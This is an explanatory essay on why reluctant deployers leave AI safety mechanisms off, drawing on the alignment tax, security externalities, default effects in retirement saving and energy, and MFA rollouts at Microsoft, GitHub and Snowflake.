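# Designing AI safety mechanisms that reluctant deployers will adopt

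## Voluntary safety mechanisms and why deployers leave them off

A voluntary safety mechanism protects a system only if the people who run the system choose to use it. Almost none of Microsoft's customers adopted an extra login check when the company made it free, but most kept it when the company later turned it on by default. The check did much the same job in both periods, but the default reduced the work customers had to do to get it. Many AI protections depend on the same kind of choice, including filters that screen a chatbot's answers and sandboxes that limit which files a coding agent can reach.

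A deployer is a person or organisation that puts an AI system into use, whether a developer serving its own model, a company building a product on someone else's, or an individual running one at home. A mitigation, or safety mechanism, is a technical measure meant to reduce harm from a deployed system. Some deployers will go to great lengths for safety, and a few will strip out any mitigation they find. Reluctant deployers fall between these groups. They don't oppose mitigations but will give up little money, time or performance for them.

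An opt-in protection is off unless the deployer turns it on. An opt-out protection, also called "on by default", is on unless the deployer turns it off. A mandate is a requirement that the deployer is not allowed to decline, whether it comes from a government or a company that controls a platform.

Uptake is the share of deployers who are running the protection, which can be far lower than the share who approve of it or have paid for it. Retention is the share who leave it on after someone else has switched it on for them. Strength is the share of harm that the protection prevents where it runs as designed. Coverage is the share of total risk that lies with deployers who are running the protection. Uptake and coverage can differ widely. Suppose a hundred companies offer a model that writes code, and ninety of them run a filter against requests for malware. If the other ten attract most of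 the people who want malware, uptake is 90% and coverage may be 20%.

### Kinds of friction

Friction is the total burden a protection places on the deployer. The easiest part to see is the price, such as a vendor's fee for each answer its moderation service checks. Setup is the work required before the protection does anything. To restrict an AI agent, an engineer has to list the folders, websites and commands it may use, then test that it can still do its job. Running the protection adds expense and delay for as long as it stays on. If a second model reads every answer before the user sees it, the deployer pays for the extra computing and the user waits longer.

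A false positive is a harmless action or request that a protection blocks or flags. For example, if a medical app's filter refuses a nurse's question about the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, the nurse may well complain or stop using the app. Broken compatibility means that things that used to work together no longer do, as when a laboratory's older software cannot open models in a safer file format. Lost capability means that the system itself can do less. If a developer removes virology papers from the training data so that the model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, the model also becomes less useful to vaccine researchers.

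Making a safety mechanism free removes only one of the reasons deployers leave it off. A free filter can still take a week to configure and annoy paying customers.

### The alignment tax

AI researchers call much of this friction the alignment tax. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want, and the tax is the extra burden that work adds. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the first recorded use to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that an aligned version of an advanced AI would need extra code and testing, and that its builders could not always do things the fastest way. He expected a careful project to take at least 50% longer than one that took every shortcut,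 or at least two years longer, whichever was less.

*Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, gives the usual definition of the tax as the extra cost of an aligned system relative to an unaligned one, including developer time, computing and lost performance as well as money. The entry describes two extremes. With no tax, alignment doesn't reduce performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, alignment makes the system useless, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Even with no tax, a deployer with no reason to refuse a protection may still leave it off if it also has no reason to install it.

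EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises two responses that Christiano proposed. One is to get actors to pay the tax, by persuading individual developers or by helping groups of them coordinate so that they all pay. The other is to reduce the tax, by advancing the kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. Christiano (2019) published the main slide from his talk in *AI alignment landscape*, and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah commented that one branch of the policy work on the slide amounts to improving our ability to pay. Mandates are a way to get the tax paid, while better engineering reduces it. Defaults fit less neatly into either response, because switching a protection on for deployers spares them the setup but leaves them with its running cost and false positives, often without their having decided to accept them.

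Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. One is a performance tax, which means the aligned model does some task worse than an unaligned version. OpenAI encountered this when it trained the first InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model trained to follow instructions using people's ratings. Scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and the team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in.

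Leike also proposed a way to put a price on such losses: measure how much extra computing the aligned model needs, when answering, to get back to the old level. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, computing doubles and the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on one task in ten and a single answer on the rest, the average rises from 1 to 1.3, a tax of 30%. (Leike's post gives 40%, which leaves out the single answer that those harder tasks would have needed anyway.)

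A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work, such as paying people to rate answers and building the software that learns from their ratings. Leike's rough guess was that this tax for InstructGPT came to 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. Most of the expense did not depend on the model's size, so the same work on a larger model would be a smaller share of its development cost, although he expected developers to assign bigger teams to bigger models.

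The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having one aligned enough to release. For GPT-3 this took about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, reusing data and code had cut the delay to about three months. He doubted that much more capable models would see the same reduction, because people would struggle to judge those models' work and developers would need new methods. All these figures come from models of about 2022, so they are more useful as examples of the categories than as estimates of current taxes.

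How much tax a deployer will accept depends heavily on the setting. Customers who use a model through an API can easily switch to a rival, and Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in that market. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious safeguards that interfered with some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and spread more widely, though the products also differed in other ways and Leike claims only a correlation. He contrasts this with AI systems that do alignment research and have no customers to lose. If that research would cost 1% of the development budget for the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%.

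The tax can also be negative. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) discusses the possibility more generally. But Leike notes that the InstructGPT comparison left out content restrictions, which may carry their own tax when the model refuses legitimate requests. This omission matters for adoption because customers benefit when a model follows their instructions well, whereas refusing to help with a crime mostly benefits the victim, who is not a customer.

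### Who pays and who benefits

A deployer may leave a protection off even when it is easy to turn on, because the deployer bears the burden while other people get the benefit. Economists call such a benefit an externality, meaning a consequence of someone's action that falls on others and does not enter that person's own accounts. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore (2006) compare insecure machines to air pollution, since the people who connect them to the internet do not bear the full consequences. They argue that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them does not suffer from the failure.

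In 2000, the economist Hal Varian asked why people spent so little on antivirus software. A typical virus of the time left the owner's files alone and used the infected computer to attack a company's website. A sensible consumer might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping a hard disk, but would have much less reason to pay the same to stop one from attacking Microsoft.

Card fraud shows a different effect of shifting the loss. American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. British banks nevertheless spent more on security than American banks and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore argue that staff grew careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. A deployer can therefore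 buy and run a protection without taking much care over whether it works.

Buyers could in principle correct this by paying more for safer products, but only if they can tell which products are safer. Anderson and Moore argue that most software buyers cannot. They borrow a model from the economist George Akerlof in which half the used cars in a town are worth $2,000, half are worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will not pay extra for quality they cannot see, so owners of good cars decline to sell at the average price, and the market price falls towards $1,000. Software vendors likewise get little reward for security. A business choosing between two AI products probably finds their safeguards at least as hard to compare as the security of other software.

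Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, applied this kind of accounting to ordinary computer users, whom security experts often described as lazy. Suppose that an attack does harm *H* to each victim, and that a piece of advice lowers the average user's chance of becoming a victim in a given year by Δ*p*. The advice is then worth Δ*p* × *H* per year to that user. Herley objected that experts recommended any advice with a benefit above zero, when the benefit should exceed the value of the effort needed to follow it.

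Few rules pass that test when victims are rare. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up, even advice that stopped every attack would have to take less than 0.98 seconds a day to pass. For phishing, in which fake websites trick people into giving up their passwords, Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fell victim each year. At ten hours per victim, the average user lost 2.22 minutes a year. Checking web addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times the time lost to phishing. Users had even less reason to worry about stolen money, because American banks covered nearly all of those losses.

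False positives made the trade-off worse for users. Browsers warn users when a website's certificate, a digital document used to verify its identity, is out of date or does not match. Herley could find no evidence that such a warning had ever saved a user from harm, and concluded that practically all of them were false alarms. He acknowledged that certificates still had value, because criminals mostly avoided using them for fear that a faulty one would set off a warning. The check therefore affected criminals' behaviour even though users saw only the nuisance. His estimates also rest on loss figures that he called scarce. His argument is stronger as an explanation of why users behaved as they did than as proof that they were right to.

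He also stressed that the burdens add up. Citing earlier work on the "compliance budget", he treated the effort that people and organisations will put into security as limited, so each new demand displaces an older one. A deployer with five safeguards in place may refuse a sixth that it would have accepted had it been the only one.

Herley's test works differently when the harm falls on outsiders. (Herley uses "externalities" mainly for the effort and other indirect costs that online crime imposes on users and banks.) A safeguard might cost a deployer $10,000 a year and prevent $100,000 of expected harm, $99,000 of which would have fallen on strangers. Society gains $90,000 from the safeguard, but the deployer loses $9,000. Better information would not change the deployer's mind, because the deployer has already calculated this correctly. For the deployer to benefit from the safeguard, either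 its cost has to fall below $1,000 or someone has to make the deployer answerable for more of the harm.

Friction and private benefit are hard to separate in practice. Anderson and Moore observe that secure replacements for some of the internet's basic protocols were struggling to win adopters, while two other security protocols, SSH and IPsec, had already spread widely. They attribute this to the immediate internal benefit that SSH and IPsec gave each firm, whatever other firms did. But a protocol that one firm can adopt alone is also easier to adopt, so lower friction could explain the difference too. The two explanations predict different outcomes for other protections. If friction determines adoption, a protection that becomes easy and automatic should spread even when strangers get most of the benefit. If private benefit determines it, deployers will leave such a protection off however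 easy it becomes, and will adopt one that helps them even if it is hard to adopt.

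## Automatic enrolment: what changing a default does

Workplace savings plans let researchers change friction while leaving the private benefit almost unchanged. Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account into which employees pay part of their salary each month, often with a matching contribution from the employer. Automatic enrolment makes the same account opt-out instead of opt-in, so the employer deducts contributions unless the employee objects.

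*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) compares employees who joined a large company after it made this switch for new staff with earlier employees, who had to sign up for themselves. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) gives the participation rates as 86% with automatic enrolment and 50% without. Many of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the company's default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few of the earlier employees had chosen. The default therefore increased participation and also influenced how much participants saved.

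People who don't opt in often have no objection to taking part. White describes an experiment on organ donation in which 82% agreed to donate when donating was the default and 42% when it was not. When participants had to choose with nothing selected in advance, 79% agreed, so most of those who didn't agree under opt-in apparently had no objection to donating. If reluctant deployers are similar, a setup screen that makes them answer yes or no could get nearly as many of them to use a protection as turning it on by default. But agreeing to donate in an experiment is a much smaller commitment than running a safeguard every day.

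### How much of the gain lasts

Higher participation does not necessarily mean higher savings. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) examined nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the contribution rate, or both, between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 employees who joined in the year after each change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. For each person, they calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced that person's savings by the end of the job, after subtracting withdrawals and any employer money forfeited by leaving early. They assumed a 5% annual return for everyone so that stock market swings would not affect the comparison.

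Extrapolating from the first year, and assuming the high acceptance of yearly increases reported in earlier research, gave an average gain of 2.6% of income. The full calculation gave 0.6%. Both figures are averages across a small sample of nine firms, and the gain varied a lot among them.

The first-year effect on behaviour was still large. At one firm, automatic enrolment raised the share of employees contributing by 72 percentage points in the fourth month, and nearly all the new contributors paid exactly the default rate. But that rate was only 2% of salary, so total contributions, including the employer's match, rose by 1.6% of income. In the terms used for AI mitigations, automatic enrolment had high uptake but low strength.

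Of the four firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone, another firm had the highest default contribution, at 5%, and the smallest effect. Employees there tended to save a lot anyway. The gap in total contributions between automatically enrolled employees and the comparison group shrank from 2.3% of income at the opt-out deadline to 0.6% by the end of the first year. Because the averages were close even though more of the automatically enrolled employees were contributing, Choi and colleagues suggested that the default had led some people to contribute less than they would otherwise have chosen. A developer who ships a weak filter as the default could have the same problem if some customers would have installed a stronger one.

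Several things reduced the gains. Employees who had to opt in raised their contributions over time and partly caught up. Many people left their jobs early, and some forfeited employer money as a result. Those who left withdrew 42% of their balances in cash. Across 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first yearly increase, 36% the second and 29% the third, whereas an earlier study had put acceptance at about 85%. A larger dataset from Vanguard, an investment company that runs many such plans, shows acceptance of about 60%. Choi and colleagues suggest that the employees in their sample may have been more aware of each increase as it came.

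Only some of this erosion has a counterpart in AI safety. At the four firms with automatic enrolment alone, the estimate starts at 2.0% of income before any adjustment for differences between the groups. Catching up and forfeited employer money reduce it by about 0.5 points, and withdrawals reduce it by roughly another 0.8. Withdrawals, the largest loss, are specific to savings, because a deployer who removes a filter does not undo the protection it gave last year. Catching up, however, would also reduce the effect of a safety default. If half the deployers of a model would have installed a filter within two years anyway, making it the default adds protection for them only in the months before they would have installed it.

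Choi and colleagues cite the economist Taha Choukhmane, who found that workers whose employer had enrolled them automatically became less likely to save in their next job if they had to opt in there, so the default had not taught them to save. Similarly, a deployer that moves to a new model or supplier has to start again with that supplier's settings, and a company that has run a filter for years because its old supplier switched it on may go without one after the move.

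### What the averages cover

Retirement saving could be an unusually favourable case for defaults. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons between opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice, covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default moved choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's choices vary). In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, the average shift was about 27 percentage points.

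The effect varied widely around the average. The default clearly increased the number of people choosing the option in 46 of the 58 comparisons, had no clear effect in ten, and clearly reduced the number in two. Chance differences between samples account for only about 2% of this variation. Defaults worked better in consumer purchases and worse in environmental choices, but these categories explained little of the variation. Someone designing a default for a new setting therefore cannot assume it will produce the average increase of 27 points.

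Jachimowicz and colleagues recorded whether each choice mainly benefited the person making it or other people, and found that this made no detectable difference to the size of the default effect. That favours friction over private benefit as the explanation, but the test is weak because it compares only 58 results from very different studies.

A more serious worry is that researchers publish their successes and not their failures. The clearest evidence comes from research on nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave the options and prices largely unchanged. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected 126 randomised trials on 23 million people, including every trial by two American government units that met their criteria, published or not. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the trials from academic journals, but by 1.4 points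 in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves.

But these trials provide almost no evidence about defaults. In the working-paper version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) left default changes out of the main analysis of both samples. The government units had tested a default change in only one trial, because institutional rules largely prevented such changes. Most of their nudges were letters and emails with simpler wording, reminders or comparisons with what other people do. The fall from 8.7 points to 1.4 is therefore a good reason to distrust a published result about a reminder email, but a weaker reason to distrust one about a default.

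The other prominent critique, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022), did include defaults, but mixed them with other methods. It reanalysed the data from *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021), which had pooled more than 400 results and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. The reanalysis used a method that estimates how many unsuccessful studies are missing, and the average fell to 0.04. For nudges that only provide information, it found evidence that the average effect is zero. For "structure" nudges, the group that contains defaults, the estimate was 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and the paper called the evidence undecided. These estimates don't show how effective defaults are on their own.

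Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, were similarly critical of the average but named defaults as an exception. They cited the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues as support, so the exception is not independent confirmation. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for missing studies, and one test suggested that the missing ones had larger rather than smaller effects, but they warned that such tests are unreliable when results vary as much as these do. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023), another meta-analysis, gives defaults an average of 0.58, but from 14 results and with a range from 0.17 to 1.00.

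The company records that Choi and colleagues used are less prone to this problem. Choi and colleagues chose nine of 86 policy changes at roughly 200 firms, based on the timing of the change and the quality of the data, not the result. At the firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, the share of employees who saved nothing fell by an average of 25 percentage points before withdrawals and 12 points after them. The first figure is close to the average of 27 points in the published studies. Defaults probably do have a large effect on participation, even if the published effects of nudges in general are badly inflated.

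### Defaults for firms

Companies choosing software are more like businesses choosing electricity than employees choosing a pension. In Switzerland, electricity suppliers made renewable power the default for existing customers, who could switch back to conventional power. Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann (2021) studied over 200,000 households and 8,000 businesses in *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults in the household and business sectors*. Around 80% of customers in each group stayed with the green option, and the effect was largely stable over at least four years. The renewable power was slightly more expensive, according to the University of Warwick, where Liebe worked.

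This measures retention, which is high for a product whose main benefit goes to other people. Firms that used more electricity also had more reason to leave, because they paid more in total for the green option, while switching back should have taken about the same effort whatever the bill. If firms were weighing the cost against the effort, heavy users should have opted out much more often, but Liebe and colleagues found that electricity consumption had only a weak effect on acceptance.

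But heavy users also tend to be larger businesses, for which the extra cost may be no bigger as a share of the budget. Renewable power also runs the same machines just as well as conventional power, so the Swiss firms faced a small extra price but none of the false positives or lost capability that come with many AI mitigations. The German evidence on households has the same limit. *How much can we nudge?* describes an earlier trial in which a green default increased uptake tenfold, at an extra cost of about ten euros a year per household.

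The contrast with the yearly savings increases suggests that people are less likely to keep a default when its burden keeps growing. The Swiss customers mostly stayed with a default that added a small cost once, while the American employees had to give up another 1% of income each year, and fewer accepted each time. Britain seems to be a counterexample, since opt-outs did not rise significantly when the minimum pension contribution went from 2% of income to 5% and then 8%. But Choi and colleagues point out that the employer's contribution, which a worker loses by opting out, also rose, from 1% to 3%. The burden of an AI filter might grow if it produced more false positives as customers put the product to new uses.

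### Why people keep defaults, and whether experts would

Researchers usually give three explanations for default effects: effort, an implied recommendation, and a reference point. They lead to different predictions about a deployer who understands the system well and has a strong preference.

The effort explanation is that people keep a default because changing it is a nuisance. Choukhmane's model of retirement saving reproduces much of what workers do by assuming that each change costs them the equivalent of $250. An expert deployer can make a similar calculation. Suppose an engineer needs two hours to remove a filter, at a cost of $200, and the filter's false positives cost the business $5 a month. The business would need 40 months to recover the $200, so it keeps the filter. If the false positives cost $500 a month, it would recover the money within two weeks, so it removes the filter.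 The cost of false positives grows with traffic but the cost of removal does not, so the largest deployers should be the first to opt out. The share of traffic covered by the filter could therefore fall much further than the share of deployers using it. The weak effect of electricity use on opting out in Switzerland is some evidence against this, at least where the burden is small.

A default can also look like advice. New employees may assume the company picked a sensible contribution rate, and a small business may assume a model's developer knows which filter it needs. An expert has less use for such advice, unless the developer has information the expert lacks, such as records of attacks on other customers. Jachimowicz and colleagues also cite an experiment in which defaults were less effective when people distrusted whoever had set them. A deployer who thinks a supplier switched on a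 filter to protect itself from lawsuits may ignore the implied recommendation.

The third explanation is that people treat the default as normal and judge every alternative as a gain or loss relative to it. Because losses tend to weigh more than gains of the same size, giving up the default feels worse than never having had it. This could affect even an expert who can opt out with one click, since removing a safeguard means giving up some protection. But a deployer who has used a model for a year without a filter may see the unfiltered model as normal and the filter as a loss of performance. On this account, a developer should find it easier to include a protection in a new product than to add it to an old one. However, the Swiss customers were already buying electricity when the default changed, and most of them stayed with the new default.

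Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to find out which explanation mattered most. Two trained coders rated how strongly each default in their collection was likely to involve effort, a recommendation or a reference point. Defaults with a stronger implied recommendation had larger effects, as did those that looked more like the status quo, although the second result weakened under a stricter statistical test. Effort made no detectable difference, but opting out was about equally easy in most of the studies, so effort may still matter. The effort of opting out varies far more outside the laboratory. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

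All three explanations predict that a default will influence an expert less if the expert strongly dislikes it. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that people's response to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they were told about the nudge. A developer can therefore tell customers that a filter is on by default without expecting many more of them to remove it, though those who already dislike the filter will probably remove it anyway.

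## Multi-factor authentication: free, on by default, then required

With multi-factor authentication (MFA), a user signs in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone app. A thief who has stolen only the password cannot sign in.

An organisation that turns on MFA protects its own accounts, so it gets much of the benefit itself. If it leaves MFA off anyway, the reason is more likely to be friction than the externalities that discourage other security spending. Microsoft has published figures on how many people used MFA as it changed the price and then the default.

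### Microsoft's business customers

Microsoft runs a sign-in service, now called Entra ID, which organisations use to control who can open their email, files and other software. Each organisation's administrators set the rules for its staff. Microsoft began offering administrators MFA in 2014 and promoted it heavily, but in 2017 only 0.7% of monthly users used MFA, even counting people who had passed a check run by another company's software.

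In 2018 Microsoft made MFA free for every customer, even those on trial accounts. A year later adoption was 1.8%. Administrators still had to configure MFA and persuade their colleagues to use it. Microsoft attributed administrators' reluctance to fear of annoying users, tight budgets, a shortage of skilled staff and a backlog of other security work.

In October 2019 Microsoft began turning on security defaults, a bundle of settings, for new customers. According to Microsoft's documentation, each employee has 14 days after first signing in to register an app that supplies the second proof, and after that must register before signing in again. Administrators then need the second proof every time they sign in, while other staff need it only when Microsoft considers it necessary, based on factors such as location and device. The bundle also blocks old email programs that cannot handle MFA. An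 administrator can turn off the whole bundle on a settings page but cannot adjust its parts.

Security defaults are therefore opt-out for the organisation but compulsory for its employees. If one administrator does nothing, all staff must enrol. This is stronger than automatic enrolment in a savings plan, which each employee can leave individually.

Weinert (2020), in *Introducing security defaults*, reported that only a few hundred of roughly 65,000 organisations had opted out of the defaults, mostly to use Conditional Access, a paid Microsoft feature that lets administrators write their own sign-in rules. By late 2023, Microsoft reported that more than 80% of new customers had kept the defaults. Opting out may have been rarer among the early organisations because they had had the settings for less than three months. Both figures understate how many organisations kept MFA, because those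 that move to Conditional Access can still require it.

In 2022 Microsoft began extending security defaults to existing customers, and more than 94% of them kept the settings on. Overall MFA use passed 25% after the change for new customers and reached just over 37% by late 2023.

Growth then seems to have slowed. Practical 365's *Slowly But Surely Entra ID Multifactor Authentication is Protecting User Accounts* cites a Microsoft figure of 38% for February 2024, and Microsoft's annual security report for 2024 gave 41%. ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day* describes the 41% as the share of enterprise customers using MFA. Practical 365's *Digital Defense Month* describes it as the share of those customers' users, which better fits how Microsoft reported the earlier figures.

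### How much of the rise the default caused

These figures suggest that price hardly mattered and the default mattered a great deal. But the pandemic began a few months after Microsoft introduced security defaults, and working from home gave employers a new reason to secure remote sign-ins. Microsoft credits both the defaults and the move to working from home for the rise to 25%.

The company said that security defaults accounted for more than half of all MFA use when total use was 37%. If the share was only slightly more than half, about 18 percentage points came from organisations that had set up MFA some other way. That alone is ten times the 1.8% of 2019, so much of the rise might have happened without the default.

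The starting point is also uncertain. Weinert wrote in January 2020 that, on the most optimistic measure, about 9% of organisational users ever encountered MFA. By late 2023, use had grown about twentyfold if the starting point was 1.8%, or about fourfold if it was 9%.

The extension to existing customers is better evidence that the default increased adoption. These organisations had been able to use MFA for free for years, including the first two years of the pandemic, but had never changed their security settings. When Microsoft turned MFA on for them, more than 94% left it on. The price had not changed and the pandemic was not new, so the most plausible reason they adopted MFA then is that they no longer had to do anything to get it.

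But Microsoft described these customers as often smaller and simpler than the rest. According to its documentation, it automatically enrols existing customers if they have no Conditional Access rules, no premium licence and nobody actively using the old email programs that the settings would block. These criteria excluded many of the customers for whom the change would have broken something. The 94% retention rate therefore applies to organisations that have few compatibility problems and rarely change their settings. A bank with twenty years of old software would be much more likely to opt out.

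Microsoft also reported that organisations with security defaults suffered 80% fewer compromises than organisations without them. The two groups differ in ways that could push this figure up or down. Some organisations without the defaults still use old email programs, and Microsoft says most sign-in attempts that lead to a compromise come through these programs. Others are cautious companies with strict rules of their own, whose low rate of compromise would make the defaults look less effective than they are. Even a fair comparison would not isolate the effect of MFA, because the defaults also block the old programs, a step Weinert linked to a 67% lower risk of compromise.

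Making MFA free may have been necessary for the default to work, even though it drew a weak response on its own. Microsoft removed the price before it changed the default, so it never tested turning on a version that customers had to pay for. Many of them might have turned it off when the bill came.

Some organisations do pay for MFA. Among employers that buy Okta's sign-in software, MFA adoption is highest in the technology sector, at 87% (Okta, *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025*, 2025). Organisations that buy sign-in software from a specialist probably care more about security than those that get it with their email, so price may matter mainly to reluctant deployers.

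### Google and GitHub

Google began enrolling individual account holders automatically in 2021. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reports that by February 2022 Google had switched on its version of MFA for over 150 million people and required it for over 2 million YouTube creators. It also reports a 50% fall in compromised accounts among these users. This appears to compare the same people before and after enrolment, which avoids the main problem with Microsoft's comparison. But without a similar group that Google did not enrol, we can't tell how much of the fall came from other changes in attacks or in Google's defences. Kim also combines the people who could opt out with the creators who could not, and gives no retention rate for either.

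The 50% and 80% reductions are well below the reduction of over 99% that Microsoft cites from formal studies of MFA. One likely reason is that some attackers get around MFA. In an "adversary in the middle" attack, a fake sign-in page passes the victim's password and code to the real site as the victim types them. A protection can therefore be weaker in use than in tests, especially once it is common enough that attackers adapt.

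GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary where software developers store and share code, went straight to requiring MFA. A hijacked developer account can harm more strangers than a hijacked office login, because the attacker can insert malicious code into software that thousands of other people install. GitHub's May 2022 announcement, *Software security starts with the developer*, reported that about 16.5% of active GitHub users used two-factor authentication, the most common form of MFA. On npm, GitHub's service for distributing JavaScript packages, the figure was 6.44%. GitHub said it would require everyone who contributed code to enrol by the end of 2023.

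GitHub phased in the requirement from March 2023, starting with groups whose privileges or actions had the greatest effect on other people's software. Nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement that year enrolled, according to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA*. Most of GitHub's users had not yet received it, so this figure is not comparable with the earlier 16.5% for the whole site. Among all active contributors, including people who only commented on other people's work, adoption rose by 54%. In spring 2025, after GitHub had extended the requirement to more groups, Microsoft put the share of contributing users with MFA at almost 50%.

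GitHub began with the accounts that could do the most damage, so the share of risk it covered was probably higher than the share of users it enrolled. Microsoft did roughly the opposite with security defaults, starting with small, simple organisations. That probably added more users per complaint than GitHub's approach but removed less risk per user.

### How GitHub reduced the friction

GitHub spent about a year on research and design before the first deadlines. It rewrote the enrolment screens, let people use its phone app as a second factor, and added passkeys, which replace a typed code with a cryptographic key stored on a device or in a password manager. It kept text messages as an option because some people had no alternative. Attackers can intercept text messages more easily, so GitHub steered everyone else towards stronger methods in the enrolment screens. The share of users using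 text messages fell by almost 25% in a year.

GitHub also sent developers regular reminders before their deadline. Mike Hanley, then GitHub's chief security officer, explained in IT Brew's *GitHub convinced 95% of code contributors to opt into 2FA* that the company did not want people to discover the requirement only when they were locked out. The staged rollout let GitHub see how each group coped before it enrolled the next.

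Most of the remaining work concerned people who lose their second factor, for example when they replace a phone. Twenty-eight days after enrolment, GitHub asked users to confirm that their setup still worked. GitHub says this check helped 25% of users fix a mistake or replace a lost factor before they were locked out. It also encouraged people to register more than one method, so that they could still get into their account if they lost a phone. For those who were locked out, a new recovery process collected the necessary details and automatically checked for signs of fraud. More than 75% of recovery requests eventually went through this process.

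Support requests about two-factor authentication fell by a third, and account recovery requests that needed substantial human work fell by 54%, although GitHub had expected to need more support staff. The fall per user was larger because more people were using the protection. Adoption among active contributors grew by 54%, and if the total number of users with two-factor authentication grew at the same rate, support requests per protected user fell by more than half.

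GitHub introduced the requirement and the new design together, so its figures don't show how much each contributed. The deadline probably explains most of the enrolment, since developers had been free to enrol before and few had. The design better explains the fall in support requests. The effect on harm is less clear. Hanley told IT Brew in 2024 that it was too early to claim any fall in breaches.

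### Snowflake: leaving the choice to each user

Snowflake runs a cloud service in which companies store and analyse data. Before July 2024 it offered MFA, but each user had to enrol personally, and a company could not require its staff to do so. In iTWire's *Snowflake admins can now make MFA mandatory, thank goodness* (2024), David Williams, a former Snowflake administrator, described repeatedly asking colleagues to enrol because he could turn it on only for himself.

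By April 2024, attackers were signing in to Snowflake customers' accounts with stolen passwords. Malware on computers outside Snowflake had collected most of these passwords, some as early as 2020. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Snowflake and Mandiant, a security company that investigated the attacks, notified about 165 customers that they might be affected. The victims included Santander and Ticketmaster, according to Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree*. Mandiant found that the affected accounts did not have MFA, the stolen passwords still worked, and the customers had not limited sign-ins to trusted locations. TechTarget reported that the login details for at least 79.7% of the accounts the attackers used had already been exposed.

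MFA would probably have stopped many of these sign-ins, since the attackers were relying on passwords. But the findings describe only the victims. If nearly all Snowflake accounts lacked MFA, the victims' accounts would be expected to lack it too, and the findings would be weak evidence of how much safer accounts with MFA were. The case shows more clearly that leaving a protection off can harm people other than the deployer. Williams put the number of Ticketmaster customers whose data leaked at 560 million, and they had no say in how Ticketmaster's staff signed in to Snowflake.

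Snowflake changed its policy quickly for new accounts and slowly for old ones. In June 2024, it said it was "developing a plan to require" MFA, according to CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says*. In July, it gave administrators a setting to require MFA for their staff. It also began prompting users without MFA to enrol, though they could dismiss the prompt for three days at a time. From October, it required MFA for password sign-ins on all new accounts except trial accounts.

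Existing customers took much longer. In late 2024, Snowflake planned to block all password-only sign-ins by November 2025. It later moved the final stage to between August and October 2026. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* attributes the latest change to customer complaints about the complexity of meeting the earlier dates.

Much of the difficulty came from other software. Some customers had programs that signed in to Snowflake automatically with a password, and some employees reached their data through separate analysis tools. Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) introduced a page where administrators could find everyone still using only a password and, if necessary, ask for more time. New accounts had none of this old software to fix, so Snowflake could change their default within months.

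### What a requirement added, and who could impose one

Microsoft moved towards requiring MFA when its defaults had left most users without it. In late 2023 it announced ready-made Conditional Access rules for larger customers. For the first 90 days the rules would only record what effect they would have had, and customers could still switch them off. In October 2024 Microsoft began requiring MFA, with no opt-out, for people signing in to the Azure portal, where administrators manage an organisation's cloud computing, or to two other administration sites. Microsoft's *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication phase 2 starting in October 2025* reports that the Azure portal requirement reached every customer in March 2025. Microsoft then announced that it would extend the requirement to command-line tools and other ways of managing Azure. It began full enforcement for the Microsoft 365 administration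 site in February 2026, a year after a softer introduction, according to Techzine's *Microsoft requires MFA for Microsoft 365 admin center* (2026).

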